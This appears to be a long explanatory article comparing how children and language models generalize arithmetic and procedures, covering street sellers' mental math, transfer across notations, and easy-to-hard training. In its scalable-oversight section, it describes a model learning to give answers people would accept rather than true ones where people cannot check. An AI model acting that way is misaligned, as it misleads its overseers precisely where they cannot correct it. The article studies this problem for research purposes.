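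Small models often get the approximate size of a product right but some of its digits wrong. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-2B solved 56%, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, compared with 44% expected by chance. The model seems to have tracked the digit's parity better than the digit itself. Two related Qwen models showed the same tendency more weakly, but a Llama and a Gemma model did not show it.

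The strongest models do much better, although measurements of their limits differ. *Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026) reports that frontier models got more than half of multiplication problems right with numbers of up to 8 digits, while smaller models' accuracy collapsed at 4 digits. All of them failed at 15 digits. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* measures difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in a problem by the number that aren't zero. Accuracy was often close to zero once this figure passed 100, the value for two 5-digit numbers without zeros.

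*LLM Mental Math*, an informal test from June 2026, reports better results. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35 on its seven problems, which run from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model had solved the hardest problem in May 2025, but the answer key then contained a rounding error, so a correct answer might have been marked wrong. The product may well also appear in the models' training text, because the problem's digits form such a neat pattern. The perfect scores are good evidence that these models could multiply numbers of moderate length, but much weaker evidence that they could multiply 9-digit numbers in general.

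The same models can solve far more advanced problems. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the later model of that name scored 98% and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Bolton and colleagues mention AI solutions to several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

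People usually learn to multiply long before they learn to prove theorems, but a model can prove theorems and still fail at long multiplication because the two tasks allow different ways of working. A model that has to give a long product at once can't go back and correct an early digit, and one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. A model looking for a proof can try several ideas, write out its reasoning, and repair a step that fails. It can also leave the arithmetic to a computer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code in Bie and colleagues' tests, its remaining errors on long sums came from not using the code or from miscopying the result.

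## Whether a skill survives a change of setting or notation

People's arithmetic can vary with the setting too. Some children who do badly in school mathematics calculate prices and change at a market stall with hardly a mistake. If they had a single general skill, they should do just as well on a worksheet.

### Street sellers in Recife

In *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985) studied five children aged 9 to 15 who sold goods on the streets of Recife, Brazil. The children had one to eight years of schooling. An interviewer posed as a customer and asked what various purchases would cost. Within a week, the same interviewer gave each child a formal test with the same numbers and operations, partly as word problems and partly as bare sums. The children solved about 98% of the market problems, 74% of the word problems and 37% of the bare sums.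 The formal test always came second, so any benefit from practice would have raised scores on that test.

The children used different methods in the two settings. When a customer asked for ten coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each, a boy of about 12 added the price of three coconuts at a time, reaching 105, 210 and 315, and then added the price of one more to get 350. He didn't use the school rule of writing a zero after the 35. On paper, the children tried to follow school routines and often confused the steps for adding with the steps for multiplying.

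Subtraction shows the difference most clearly. In *Revisiting Mathematics In and Out of School*, Carraher and Schliemann describe how a seller might take 58 from 253. He splits 58 into 53 and 5, takes away 53 to reach 200, then takes away 5 to reach 195, without ever borrowing. The same method would solve 304 − 107 by taking away 104 and then 3, with no trouble from the zero, which many third-graders find difficult. Both this method and column subtraction work because taking a number away in parts gives the same result as taking it away all at once. The sellers used that fact comfortably in mental arithmetic, so their trouble at school was probably with the written procedure.

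Street arithmetic also has limits. A seller who multiplies by repeated addition can quickly add three 50s, but nothing in his work requires him to notice that fifty 3s come to the same amount. Carraher and Schliemann therefore think schools would be mistaken to imitate the market. In the other direction, *Candy Selling and Math Learning* reports that candy sellers with some schooling used limited parts of their school mathematics in their trade.

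### Market sellers in Kolkata and Delhi

Five children are too few to show how common this pattern is. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, tested 1,436 children who worked in Indian markets, most of whom also attended school.

In Kolkata, researchers posing as shoppers bought two kinds of goods from each of 201 children. They asked for unusual quantities so that the children couldn't rely on memorized prices. For example, 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram cost 16 rupees, and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram cost 21. The child had to ask for 37 rupees and give 163 in change from a 200-rupee note. If the child quoted a wrong total, the shopper asked them to check it. In each of three such purchases, 95% to 98% of the children were right by the second try, and most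 did the sums in their heads.

The same children did much worse on a standard school test. Only 54% could subtract one two-digit number from another, and 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit. Almost all had attended the grade that teaches subtraction, and only 13% had left before the end of the grade that teaches division. Reading and writing weren't the main obstacle, because only 3% solved a similar division problem posed aloud.

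The pattern was the same in Delhi, where 400 sellers got 96% to 99% of real sales right by the second try. Only 15% of them could do the written division, and 11% could do it when a researcher read the problem aloud.

The division scores make the gap look larger than it is. A sale requires multiplication, addition and subtraction, but not long division, so selling gives children little practice at it. In Delhi, Banerjee and colleagues also accepted prices that the sellers had rounded by a rupee or to a nearby multiple of five, as is normal in these markets. Subtraction is a fairer comparison, since every seller must give change. But only 51% of the Delhi sellers passed the written subtraction test, so a large gap remains.

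The researchers then asked the Delhi sellers about five imaginary sales that were progressively less like their own work. They asked 200 pupils of similar age at nearby schools the same questions. Both groups could use pen and paper.

| Imaginary sale | Sellers correct by second try | Schoolchildren correct by second try |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar goods at the usual price | 96% | 96% |
| Familiar goods at a new price | 88% | 98% |
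| The same, plus a second, unfamiliar item | 69% | 96% |
| One unfamiliar item in unfamiliar units | 63% | 95% |
| Two unfamiliar items in unfamiliar units | 61% | 94% |

"Unfamiliar units" means, for example, that a child who sold vegetables by the kilogram had to price bananas by the piece. Most sellers could handle a new price and many could handle new goods, so their knowledge evidently wasn't limited to particular items. But their performance declined even on problems that were still quite unlike school exercises. Part of the decline comes from the extra steps a second item requires. Unfamiliarity seems to matter too, because one unfamiliar item was almost as hard as two.

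The sellers also changed their methods. Only 4% used pen and paper for goods from their own stall, compared with 41% for two items in unfamiliar units and 58% for bare sums. Banerjee and colleagues think that problems resembling schoolwork lead sellers to try school methods they have never mastered, as seems to have happened in Recife. Or the sellers may simply have used paper when a problem was too hard to do in their heads.

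### Schoolchildren in a pretend market

The Delhi schoolchildren had the opposite difficulty. They did better than the sellers on written division, which 56% could do. They then sold things to a researcher in a pretend market with plastic goods and money. Even with pen and paper and unlimited time, only 63%, 51% and 69% got the three sales right.

The same pupils got about 96% of the imaginary sales right, so they could do the arithmetic of a sale when someone presented it as a question. The pretend market required them to combine several steps, and their methods for each step were slow. Some worked out 24 × 8 by writing down eight 24s and adding them, and about one in six used tally marks or similar counting methods extensively. The average pupil wrote 102 numbers during the exercises. The researchers also can't rule out that the pupils did badly because they found the game exciting or strange.

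A later study with 271 other schoolchildren made the pretend market more realistic by removing the pen and paper and allowing four minutes for each sale. Only 10% gave the right change, while 85% of sellers in the same study got a real sale right.

The researchers also wrote a problem they hoped would feel familiar to both groups. A boy called Vishal takes 200 rupees to the market, where peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and tomatoes cost 90. He buys 450 grams of peas, which come to 45 rupees, and 200 grams of tomatoes, which come to 18. The children had to work out how much money he had left, which is 137 rupees. Without pen and paper, 36% of the sellers got this right at the first attempt, compared with 1% of the schoolchildren.

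The story may have been equally familiar to both groups, but the pupils were less used to working without paper. In the earlier study, 96% of them had used paper on the school test. The 1% result therefore shows that these pupils lacked a fast mental method, not that they couldn't apply arithmetic to shopping. The sellers also did worse than one might expect. Almost two-thirds of them at first failed a problem much like the ones they solve at work when it was told as a story about somebody else.

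### Other explanations for the gap

Memorized prices are unlikely to explain the sellers' success, because the quantities were unusual. Help from other people or calculators is also an unlikely explanation, since only 2% of the Delhi sellers received help during the sales and only one child used a calculator.

The sellers' difficulty with school problems doesn't seem to come from trying less hard when no real money is at stake. Sellers who earned 10 rupees for every correct answer did no better on the school test than those who received a fixed payment. A chance to win gifts didn't improve the schoolchildren's scores either. Nerves don't seem to explain the sellers' difficulty, since those who started with market problems reported less stress but were no better at subtraction afterwards.

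Banerjee and colleagues encouraged some sellers to think of a bare sum as a sale, or to round the numbers first. These hints made no detectable difference, even though many sellers already used rounding at work. The Hechinger Report gives the example of 490 × 20, which a seller might work out as 500 × 20 minus 10 × 20. Schoolchildren who received hints on the story about Vishal also improved no more than those who just had a second try.

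Changing the wording had a smaller effect than moving from the market to a school test. When the researchers asked addition and multiplication questions aloud, using the same numbers with and without a concrete context, the sellers got 72% right with the context and 64% without it. The schoolchildren got 73% right with the context and 78% without it. Most of the difference between the stall and the school test must therefore come from something else, such as the operations involved or the methods the children chose.

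The comparison between the two groups is also limited because the researchers didn't decide which children worked in a market. Child labour is illegal in India, so there was no list of sellers to sample from. In the third study, about one in five of those approached declined to take part. The schoolchildren in the second study were also about a grade ahead of the sellers. The sellers scored about the same on the school test as other children in their regions, so families hadn't chosen them for their school arithmetic. But families may well prefer to leave the stall to a child who is quick at mental sums. Esther Duflo, one of the researchers, told The Hechinger Report that she doesn't know how the sellers learned to calculate so quickly.

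This kind of selection can't explain why the same child succeeds at the stall and fails on the test. Among the sellers, those still in school did almost twice as well on bare sums as those who had left, but no better on the story about Vishal. So schooling was linked to better school arithmetic but not to better market arithmetic.

### The same plan as text, graph or code

In markets and schools, the notation, method and setting all change at once, but with language models researchers can change the notation alone. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses everyday tasks in which some steps can happen at the same time. Making a salad, for instance, involves preparing the vegetables (30 minutes), preparing the dressing (10 minutes), and then combining and serving them (5 minutes). With enough helpers, the first two steps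 can overlap, so the shortest possible time is 35 minutes. In general, the shortest time is the total time of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

The researchers wrote each problem in three forms:

- **Text** describes the steps, their times and their order in ordinary English.
- **Graph** lists which step leads to which and how long each one takes, then asks for the longest route from start to end.
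- **Code** gives a short program that finds the longest route, together with its input, and asks what the program will return.

Models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights were trained on one form and tested on all three. Some learned from correct answers or worked solutions, and others through reinforcement learning. Most got much better at the form they practised, but their gains on the other forms were unreliable, and sometimes they got worse.

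A model trained to find the longest route through graphs didn't use that procedure on a text problem about a fishing trip. Buying a rod and buying bait could overlap, so the trip would take 80 minutes, but the model added up the times for all the steps and answered 85.

Lin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on more than one form. A training step here is one round of adjustments to the weights.

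| Training | Correct on new text problems |
|---|---|
| 40 steps on graphs, then 40 on text | 78.2% |
| 80 steps on text | 69.8% |
| 40 steps on text | 53.8% |
| 40 steps on text, then 40 on graphs | 43.1% |
| 40 steps on graphs and text mixed together | 38.2% |
| 40 steps on code, then 40 on text | 38.2% |

Training on graphs alone did little for text problems, but it made later training on text more effective. On a problem about mowing a lawn, the model trained only on text followed one chain of steps and answered 75 minutes. The model trained on graphs and then on text worked out both possible chains and correctly chose the longer one, 85 minutes. When the text training came first, accuracy on text ended up lower than after 40 steps on text alone, so the graph training seems to have undone some of what the model had learned.

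Starting with code didn't help, probably because the model had learned the code problems poorly. The benefit of starting with graphs was uncertain in a second model family, where accuracy on text was 63.1% after training on graphs and then text, and 61.3% after training on text alone. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, however, training on code before text raised accuracy from 38.5% to 43.5%.

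These results cover only what small models gain from extra training. Lin and colleagues did not test larger models because these already did reasonably well at such planning without it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the strongest models can transfer a procedure from one notation to another.

### How well people carry procedures across formats

Lin and colleagues say that people, unlike their models, can generalize across representations with only minimal exposure to the new one. They did not test people themselves, but rely on earlier research on analogy, including Gentner's theory of structure mapping.

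The market data count against this as a general claim. Many of the sellers had far more than minimal exposure, with years spent in both settings, and still couldn't use their arithmetic in both. Encouraging sellers to think of a bare sum as a sale made no difference, even though it pointed directly to the connection.

But the sellers faced a harder task than the models. The planning problems required the same procedure in every form, whereas markets and schools use different procedures. A seller who splits 58 into 53 and 5 can't use that step in column subtraction. Only an understanding of why both methods work carries over, and the seller may never have put that into words.

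The questions that changed only the wording and kept the same numbers are a closer match to the planning experiment, and on these the children's scores changed by only five to eight percentage points. The schoolchildren also did very well on imaginary sales when they could use their usual written methods. So people seem able to apply a procedure to a problem with new wording, but they do much worse when the new setting requires a different method. Even coping with new wording may depend on long experience, since Indian pupils routinely solve word problems at school. In Recife, where the numbers were also the same, the children did twice as well on word problems as on bare sums, but there were only five children, and they tended to switch methods.

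### Connecting quantities with symbols

Young children face an earlier change of notation when they learn that the numeral 7 stands for the same amount as seven dots. Strock, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic numerical generalization through representational alignment*, studied this step in a neural network loosely modelled on the parts of the brain that process visual quantities. The network first learned to choose the larger of two groups of one to nine dots, and then to connect dots with handwritten digits in one of two ways.

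One version practised comparing dots with digits, such as deciding whether five dots or the digit 7 was larger. The other learned to give dots and digits the same labels, as children learn to say "seven" for both, and kept practising dot comparisons. The researchers then tested both versions on choosing the larger of two digits, which neither had practised.

| Training that connected the formats | Correct on pairs of digits | Match between dots and digits inside the network |
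|---|---|---|
| Comparing dots with digits | 82% | 0.94 |
| Giving both the same labels | 59% | 0.47 |

Guessing would give 50%. For the last column, the researchers placed the network's internal responses to each quantity and each digit along a line by similarity, then measured how closely the two sets of positions agreed. A value of 1 would mean the positions were perfectly correlated. In the first version, the value was 0.25 before the connecting stage.

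Strock and colleagues conclude that the skill transferred from dots to digits when the network's representations of the two aligned. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers measured the alignment without changing it directly, so they can't show that it caused the improvement. The first version may have done better simply because its training was closer to the test on two digits. It had already practised choosing the larger number in pairs that always included a digit, while the second version had practised naming digits but never comparing them.

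The connection also didn't preserve the original skill. When the first version then practised only with digits, its accuracy on dots fell from above 94% to about 75%. The internal order of dots and digits still matched, but their positions had moved further apart.

For children, practice with quantities alone may not be enough to improve school arithmetic. Dillon, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive science in the field*, ran a randomized trial in 214 Indian preschools with 1,540 children, whose average age was just under five. In some of the preschools, children spent four months playing games that exercised their sense of number and shape. According to J-PAL's *Informal Math Games to Improve Children's Readiness for Learning School Mathematics*, the games produced lasting gains in skills such as comparing groups of dots. They also briefly helped the children with the symbols used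 in preschool, but didn't improve their learning of formal mathematics in the first year of primary school.

A smaller study had a slightly better result. *Effects of Non-Symbolic Approximate Number Practice on Symbolic Numerical Abilities* reports that Pakistani children who practised adding groups of dots were faster on a later numeral addition test than children who had practised with line lengths or brightness. The dot group was no more accurate, though, and the researchers hadn't measured the children's arithmetic beforehand.

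Banerjee and colleagues describe two later trials in Delhi that tried to connect the two kinds of knowledge. Children in preschool, kindergarten and first grade played group games that alternated between quantities and symbols, and made lasting gains in both intuitive and school mathematics. This suggests the earlier games failed to help with schoolwork because they gave children too little practice linking what they knew to the symbols.

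Including both formats in the lessons may not be enough, however. The language model trained on a mixture of graphs and text did worse on text than the one trained for the same number of steps on text alone. Each problem in that mixture came in a single form, so the model could treat graphs and text as two separate tasks. By contrast, a learner deciding whether five dots are more than the digit 7 has to use both formats in the same problem.

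## Whether practice on easy problems helps with hard ones

A learner may also meet problems that are harder but familiar in kind, setting and notation. Examples include longer sums, a word problem that takes eight steps instead of two, and a college physics question after high-school ones.

### Training on what people can check

Easy-to-hard generalization matters for AI because training usually depends on someone saying which answers are good, and models increasingly do work that people can't reliably judge. *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of people who have to judge a model's code but can't tell from reading it whether it will run properly. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that even people with a PhD, or studying for one, get as many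 as 40% of some specialized physics questions wrong.

Researchers call the problem of rewarding a model correctly when people can't check its answers scalable oversight. AISI describes the general approach as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge, for instance by having two strong models debate in front of a human judge. A simpler idea is to train a model only on questions whose answers people can check, and hope that what it learns carries over to the rest. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes the hope that a model will learn to tell the truth from questions people can answer, and then also tell the truth on questions they can't.

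The hope that practice on easy problems will help with hard ones faces the same difficulty as telling plus from quus. On questions that people check correctly, "give the true answer" and "give the answer people would accept" produce the same answers. The rules differ only where people can't tell which answer is true, so nobody can correct the model there.

Weak-to-strong generalization is a related idea that deals with a different flaw in the training data. Researchers train a strong model on answers from a weaker one, which stands in for a human supervisor, and test whether the strong model becomes more accurate than those answers. The answers can cover hard questions, but some are wrong, so the strong model has to avoid learning the mistakes. In easy-to-hard generalization, the answers are right but cover only easy questions, so the model has to go beyond what it was taught. Success at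 one is therefore weak evidence of success at the other.

### Two results in favor of easy problems

Hase and colleagues tested language models on school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge questions that combine several facts, and arithmetic word problems. They sorted the questions by measures such as grade level, experts' ratings and the number of steps in the solution. In the main experiments, they didn't change the model's weights but put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. They then measured how much of the benefit of hard examples a model could get from easy ones:

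share recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, hard examples or no examples. Suppose a model gets 50% right without examples, 60% after hard ones and 58% after easy ones. The easy examples then give 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do.

With Llama-2-70b, a language model from 2023, easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the benefit. They recovered less when the gap in difficulty was very large. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% and third-grade examples 57%. Easy examples could even work better than hard ones if the hard ones contained more mistakes. When 10% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, models that learned from the easy ones did better on college questions.

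Ten third-grade questions can hardly teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples instead draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. This is still encouraging for supervision, where the aim may be to get a model to use what it knows. But people already knew the answers to all the test questions, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some of them were in the pretraining text. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about questions that nobody can answer yet.

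Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, asked whether a model that grades solutions generalizes further than one that writes them. Checking is often easier than solving, and a grader can check the solution to a hard problem one step at a time. They used competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained graders on levels 1 to 3 to judge whether each step of a solution was correct, then used them on all five levels. In one experiment, they used the grader's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, including on hard problems for which they gave the model no answers.

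| Training of a model with 7 billion weights | Correct on levels 1–3 | Correct on levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions, levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Worked solutions, all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% |
| Worked solutions, levels 1–3, then rewards from the grader | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The model that practised with the grader did best, even though it had no human help with hard problems. But most of its improvement was on the easy levels. The rise from 14.9% to 16.0% on the hard ones is about three more problems out of roughly 260.

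Graders were more useful for choosing among many attempts at the same problem. A larger model, also trained only on the easy levels, solved at most 46.0% of all the problems when the researchers took the most common answer among 256 attempts, and 52.5% when a grader helped choose among 1,024. Sun and colleagues found that this helped more on the harder problems. A grader trained on introductory programming exercises also helped with more advanced ones. When it picked the best of 16 programs, the share of tasks that a model solved completely rose from 8% to 13%, although at competition level it rose only from 1% to 3%.

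### Ten levels of difficulty

In 2025, Benjamin Pikus, Pratyush Ranjan Tiwari and Burton Ye reached almost the opposite conclusion. They found that models improved most when reinforcement learning used only the hardest problems, and that easy problems helped little, according to the summary in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025).

Kordi and colleagues suspected that such studies disagreed partly because most had relied on people's judgments of difficulty and split the problems into only two or three groups. They used item response theory, which testing organizations use to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of test-takers. Their test-takers were language models, and they collected published results for between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six sets of questions. The sets covered school science, arithmetic word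 problems, competition mathematics, more advanced academic questions and two kinds of reasoning puzzle.

They used the simplest version of the theory, the Rasch model, which places ability and difficulty on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 1, because the two are equal. Its chance is 73% on a question of difficulty 0 and 12% on one of difficulty 3. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the right and wrong answers together.

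The researchers then divided each set into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion weights, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. They compared the models' accuracy on these tests with their accuracy before fine-tuning.

Training helped most on groups next to the one the model had practised. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, whether the test questions were harder or easier, and at large gaps accuracy often fell below its level before training. For example, a 14-billion-weight model trained on the easiest tenth of the academic questions improved on other easy groups but did much worse on the harder half. On one set of reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest groups made models worse at the easy ones. On arithmetic word problems, however, the Qwen models' gains carried over moderately to other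 difficulty levels, though the Llama models' gains mostly did not.

These findings are good evidence that fine-tuning on one level of difficulty isn't enough for all the others. But the groups were small, with about 76 questions each in the smallest set and 1,200 in the largest, and each model went through its group five times, so some of the losses may come from fitting those few questions too closely. On the school science questions, scores changed almost nowhere, at any level. The models may have had little left to gain from any training on these questions. The researchers can't rule this out because they didn't score a model on the group it had practised.

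The results also conflict less with those of Hase and colleagues than they seem to. Easy examples can recover 100% of the benefit of hard ones even when that benefit is small, as when both raise a model's accuracy by one percentage point. The training differed too. Ten examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, whereas fine-tuning does and can overwrite abilities the model already had.

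### Hard for whom?

Kordi and colleagues also compared their difficulty scores with the measures people use to judge difficulty. A correlation of 1 would mean that both rank the questions in the same order, and 0 that the two rankings are unrelated. The number of solution steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on arithmetic word problems, but −0.08 on competition mathematics. Answer length had a correlation of 0.56 on competition mathematics, but −0.28 on the academic questions. School grade was also a poor guide.

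"Easy" therefore means different things in these studies. Questions that are easy for people can range from easy to hard for models, so a model trained on them may see a mixture of difficulties. This may be one reason easy examples worked so well for Hase and colleagues. Difficulty for people is the relevant kind for supervision, since the training data will consist of what people can check. The ten-group experiment suggests that supervisors should avoid choosing only checkable questions that the model also finds easy, but it doesn't show that training on what people can check would fail.

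Children and models also differ in what is difficult for them. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models that can process both pictures and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six multiple-choice tasks covered mathematics, vocabulary, understanding sentences, completing visual patterns, rotating shapes mentally and understanding other people's beliefs and feelings.

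The test adapted to each child, so that a five-year-old didn't have to struggle through fractions. Only the more able children saw the hardest questions, so the raw percentages aren't comparable. To correct for this, the researchers used item response theory to estimate how difficult each question would be for all the children. They gave every question to each model at least ten times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and counted how often the model was right.

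Models tended to do better on the questions that children found easier, but the correlations were mostly small. The correlations were slightly higher for larger models. In mathematics, children were relatively good at addition and finding a missing number, and relatively bad at multiplication and fractions. Compared with the children, models were weaker at addition and stronger at fractions. The models' hardest mathematical task was counting the objects in a picture, which many children can do before they start school.

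These comparisons are relative to each group's own average, so they don't mean that children add better than the best models. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question in the analysis correctly, so the researchers couldn't calculate which questions were harder for them. Part of the difference may also come from school, where children learn fractions years after addition, while a model's training text includes both throughout. Still, a curriculum that starts with what six-year-olds can do would not necessarily start with what is easy for a model.

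The models' mistakes were more like the children's than the difficulty of individual questions would suggest. In mathematics, the smallest models chose wrong answers in proportions closest to those of the less able children, and larger models were closer to the more able children.

### Problems that a model sometimes solves

In reinforcement learning, how much a model learns from a problem depends on how hard the problem is for that model. In GRPO, a common version, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training favors the attempts that earn more reward than the group's average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem one time in 100 will fail all of 16 attempts 85% of the time, so most of its practice on that problem is wasted.

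*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports that GRPO did little for problems that a model had failed 64 times out of 64. Rewriting those problems in easier forms, such as multiple choice, worked better. After training on the rewritten versions, the model also did better on the originals. These were the same problems in a different format, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the model got better at new hard problems.

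This also helps explain why easy problems work better in some experiments and hard ones in others. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion weights practised on the same kind of competition problems that Sun and colleagues used. It solved 29.0% of level 4 problems after training on levels 1 to 3, but only 12.5% after training on all five levels. *Chart-RL* (2026) found the reverse with questions about charts. Training on hard questions raised a model's scores on two tests from about 35 and 36 to about 41, while training on easy ones slightly lowered both.

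But the model already got the "hard" chart questions right about 20% of the time when training began, so it had successes to learn from. It soon reached about 90% on the easy questions and then stopped improving. The small mathematics model probably had very few successes on the hardest problems. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about programming and recommends problems of intermediate difficulty. Easy problems brought quick gains that may have been overfitting, and hard ones brought slow progress because the model rarely succeeded.

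Mixing easy problems with hard ones doesn't always help models solve the hard ones. *POPE* (2026) found that progress on hard problems levelled off sooner when easy ones were added than when models trained on the hard ones alone. In *Learning from Less* (2026), models that practised counting problems of mixed difficulty coped with harder ones, while those that practised only easy problems did not. On problems about graphs, neither kind of training got models past the easy level, partly because their answers reached the length limit.

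The size of the gap between levels may matter. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) studied mixtures in which each level required a fixed multiple of the reasoning steps in the level below. With a large multiple, models mastered the short problems and then made no visible progress on the longer ones for a long time. With a small multiple, progress at each level led to progress at the next. This resembles the finding that fine-tuning helps most at neighbouring levels. The order of practice may matter too. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training on easy tasks before hard ones usually worked best, though in one of its environments the advantage was only two or three percentage points.

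Difficulty is hard to measure from a few attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing 16 attempts in a row, and so may seem unable to solve it. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examined a group of problems on which models had reportedly learned very little. The group contained either 74 or 228 problems, depending on how the researchers combined the measurements. The models did improve on the problems originally identified, but at about a third of the usual rate.

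The training method also matters. Lin and colleagues' small models often failed to transfer a planning procedure from graphs to text, but they did better when only the difficulty changed. Practice on simpler plans improved performance on more complex ones with every method except the most basic kind of supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning worked best. The ten-group experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, so its results may underestimate what other methods can do.

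Difficulty matters much less when a model learns from a stronger one. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own solution and is trained, at every step, to favour words to which a teacher model gives a higher probability than the student does. The study compared three sets of 25,000 mathematics problems: ones the teacher had solved in all four of its attempts, ones it had never solved, and a random selection. Students reached nearly the same accuracy with all three sets. Even grade-school problems produced more than 80% of the usual gain.

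The researchers conclude that the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning instead of its answers. A teacher that fails to finish a problem can still show which next step looks sensible, whereas a reward for the final answer gives no such help. But distillation needs a teacher that is already better at hard problems, so it doesn't by itself provide a way to train a model when no better one is available.

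### What children carry over from practice

Studies of arithmetic practice in children bear on the question less directly, because they compare practised problems with unpractised ones, or one operation with another, rather than easy practice with hard practice. But they do show that practice on some problems can help little with others, even closely related ones.

In *Does Multi-Component Strategy Training Improve Calculation Fluency*, Koponen, Sorvo and colleagues (2018) worked with 69 Finnish children in second to fourth grade who were slow at simple sums. For 12 weeks, the children had two 45-minute lessons and two short game sessions a week. Teachers showed them how to work out a new sum from one they knew, such as finding 7 + 6 by adding one to 6 + 6. The researchers compared them with 69 classmates who had the next-lowest scores and received ordinary teaching. The table shows the average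 number of correct answers in two minutes.

| Test and group | Before | After | Five months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: trained children | 19.3 | 26.4 | 26.1 |
| Addition: classmates | 23.1 | 27.3 | 30.5 |
| Subtraction: trained children | 14.8 | 16.2 | 18.9 |
| Subtraction: classmates | 17.4 | 22.0 | 24.1 |

The trained children almost caught up with their classmates in addition but fell further behind in subtraction. A child who knows that 6 + 7 = 13 can solve 13 − 6 if she sees that subtraction undoes addition. The lessons covered many links between sums, but not the link between addition and subtraction. The comparison isn't a strict experiment, because the researchers didn't assign children to the groups at random and the classmates started ahead. The trained children had also improved at addition in the two months before the lessons began, so the lessons may not account for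 all of their later gain.

A much smaller study, *An open trial assessment of "The Number Race"* (Wilson, Revkin and colleagues, 2006), found improvement in subtraction but not in addition. Nine children with mathematical difficulties played a computer game for about eight hours over five weeks. They mainly compared quantities, and the difficulty adjusted to each child. Their accuracy at subtraction rose by an average of 23%. Practice on an easier skill might have helped with a harder one, but the game's higher levels also included some small subtractions, and there was no comparison group, so the children might have improved anyway.

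*Atypical cognitive training-induced learning and brain plasticity* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether practice helps with new problems of the same kind. In the study, 35 autistic children and 28 other children, all aged 8 to 11, had five days of one-to-one practice on a fixed set of addition problems. Both groups became faster at the problems they had practised. Only the autistic children became reliably faster at similar problems they hadn't practised, and neither group became more accurate on these.

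The children's descriptions of their methods suggest a reason. After the training, most of the non-autistic children usually remembered the answers to practised problems, whereas nearly half of the autistic children still mostly worked them out by a rule. Remembering an answer is efficient when a problem is repeated, but it doesn't help with a new one. The groups were small, and they may have differed in other ways that affected their speed. If this explanation is right, repeating a few problems until the answers are automatic can reduce a child's practice with the method she would need for new ones.

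## Combining known parts, and the order of teaching them

A child who knows what "hop", "twice" and "around the chair" mean can follow "hop twice around the chair" the first time she hears it, though she has to combine the parts herself. Sometimes the order of the parts matters too. Doubling a number and then taking away 3 gives a different answer from taking away 3 and then doubling.

Some theories of learning take this kind of generalization for granted. For example, the recursive counting program of Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman assumes that a young child can chain simple mental operations without being shown how to combine them.

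### Two screens and a car

Piantadosi and Aslin (2016), in *Compositional Reasoning in Early Childhood*, tested that assumption on 21 children aged about three and a half to four and a half. A car decorated with red or blue dots or stars appeared on a touchscreen, then drove behind a screen that could change the decoration. A red screen turned the decoration red, and a screen with stars turned dots into stars. The children practised with one screen at a time until they could predict the result in five out of six trials.

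In the test, the car passed behind two screens in a row without coming into view between them. The children chose its new look from four pictures, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. They never found out whether they were right, so they couldn't learn how to combine screens during the test.

The children were right about half the time with one screen, and almost as often with two. When one screen changed the colour and the other changed the pattern, they scored 50% or 55%, depending on which came first. Using only one of the screens can't explain these scores, because it always gives a wrong answer when both features change. But when both screens changed the same feature, for example from red to blue and back to red, the children did no better than guessing.

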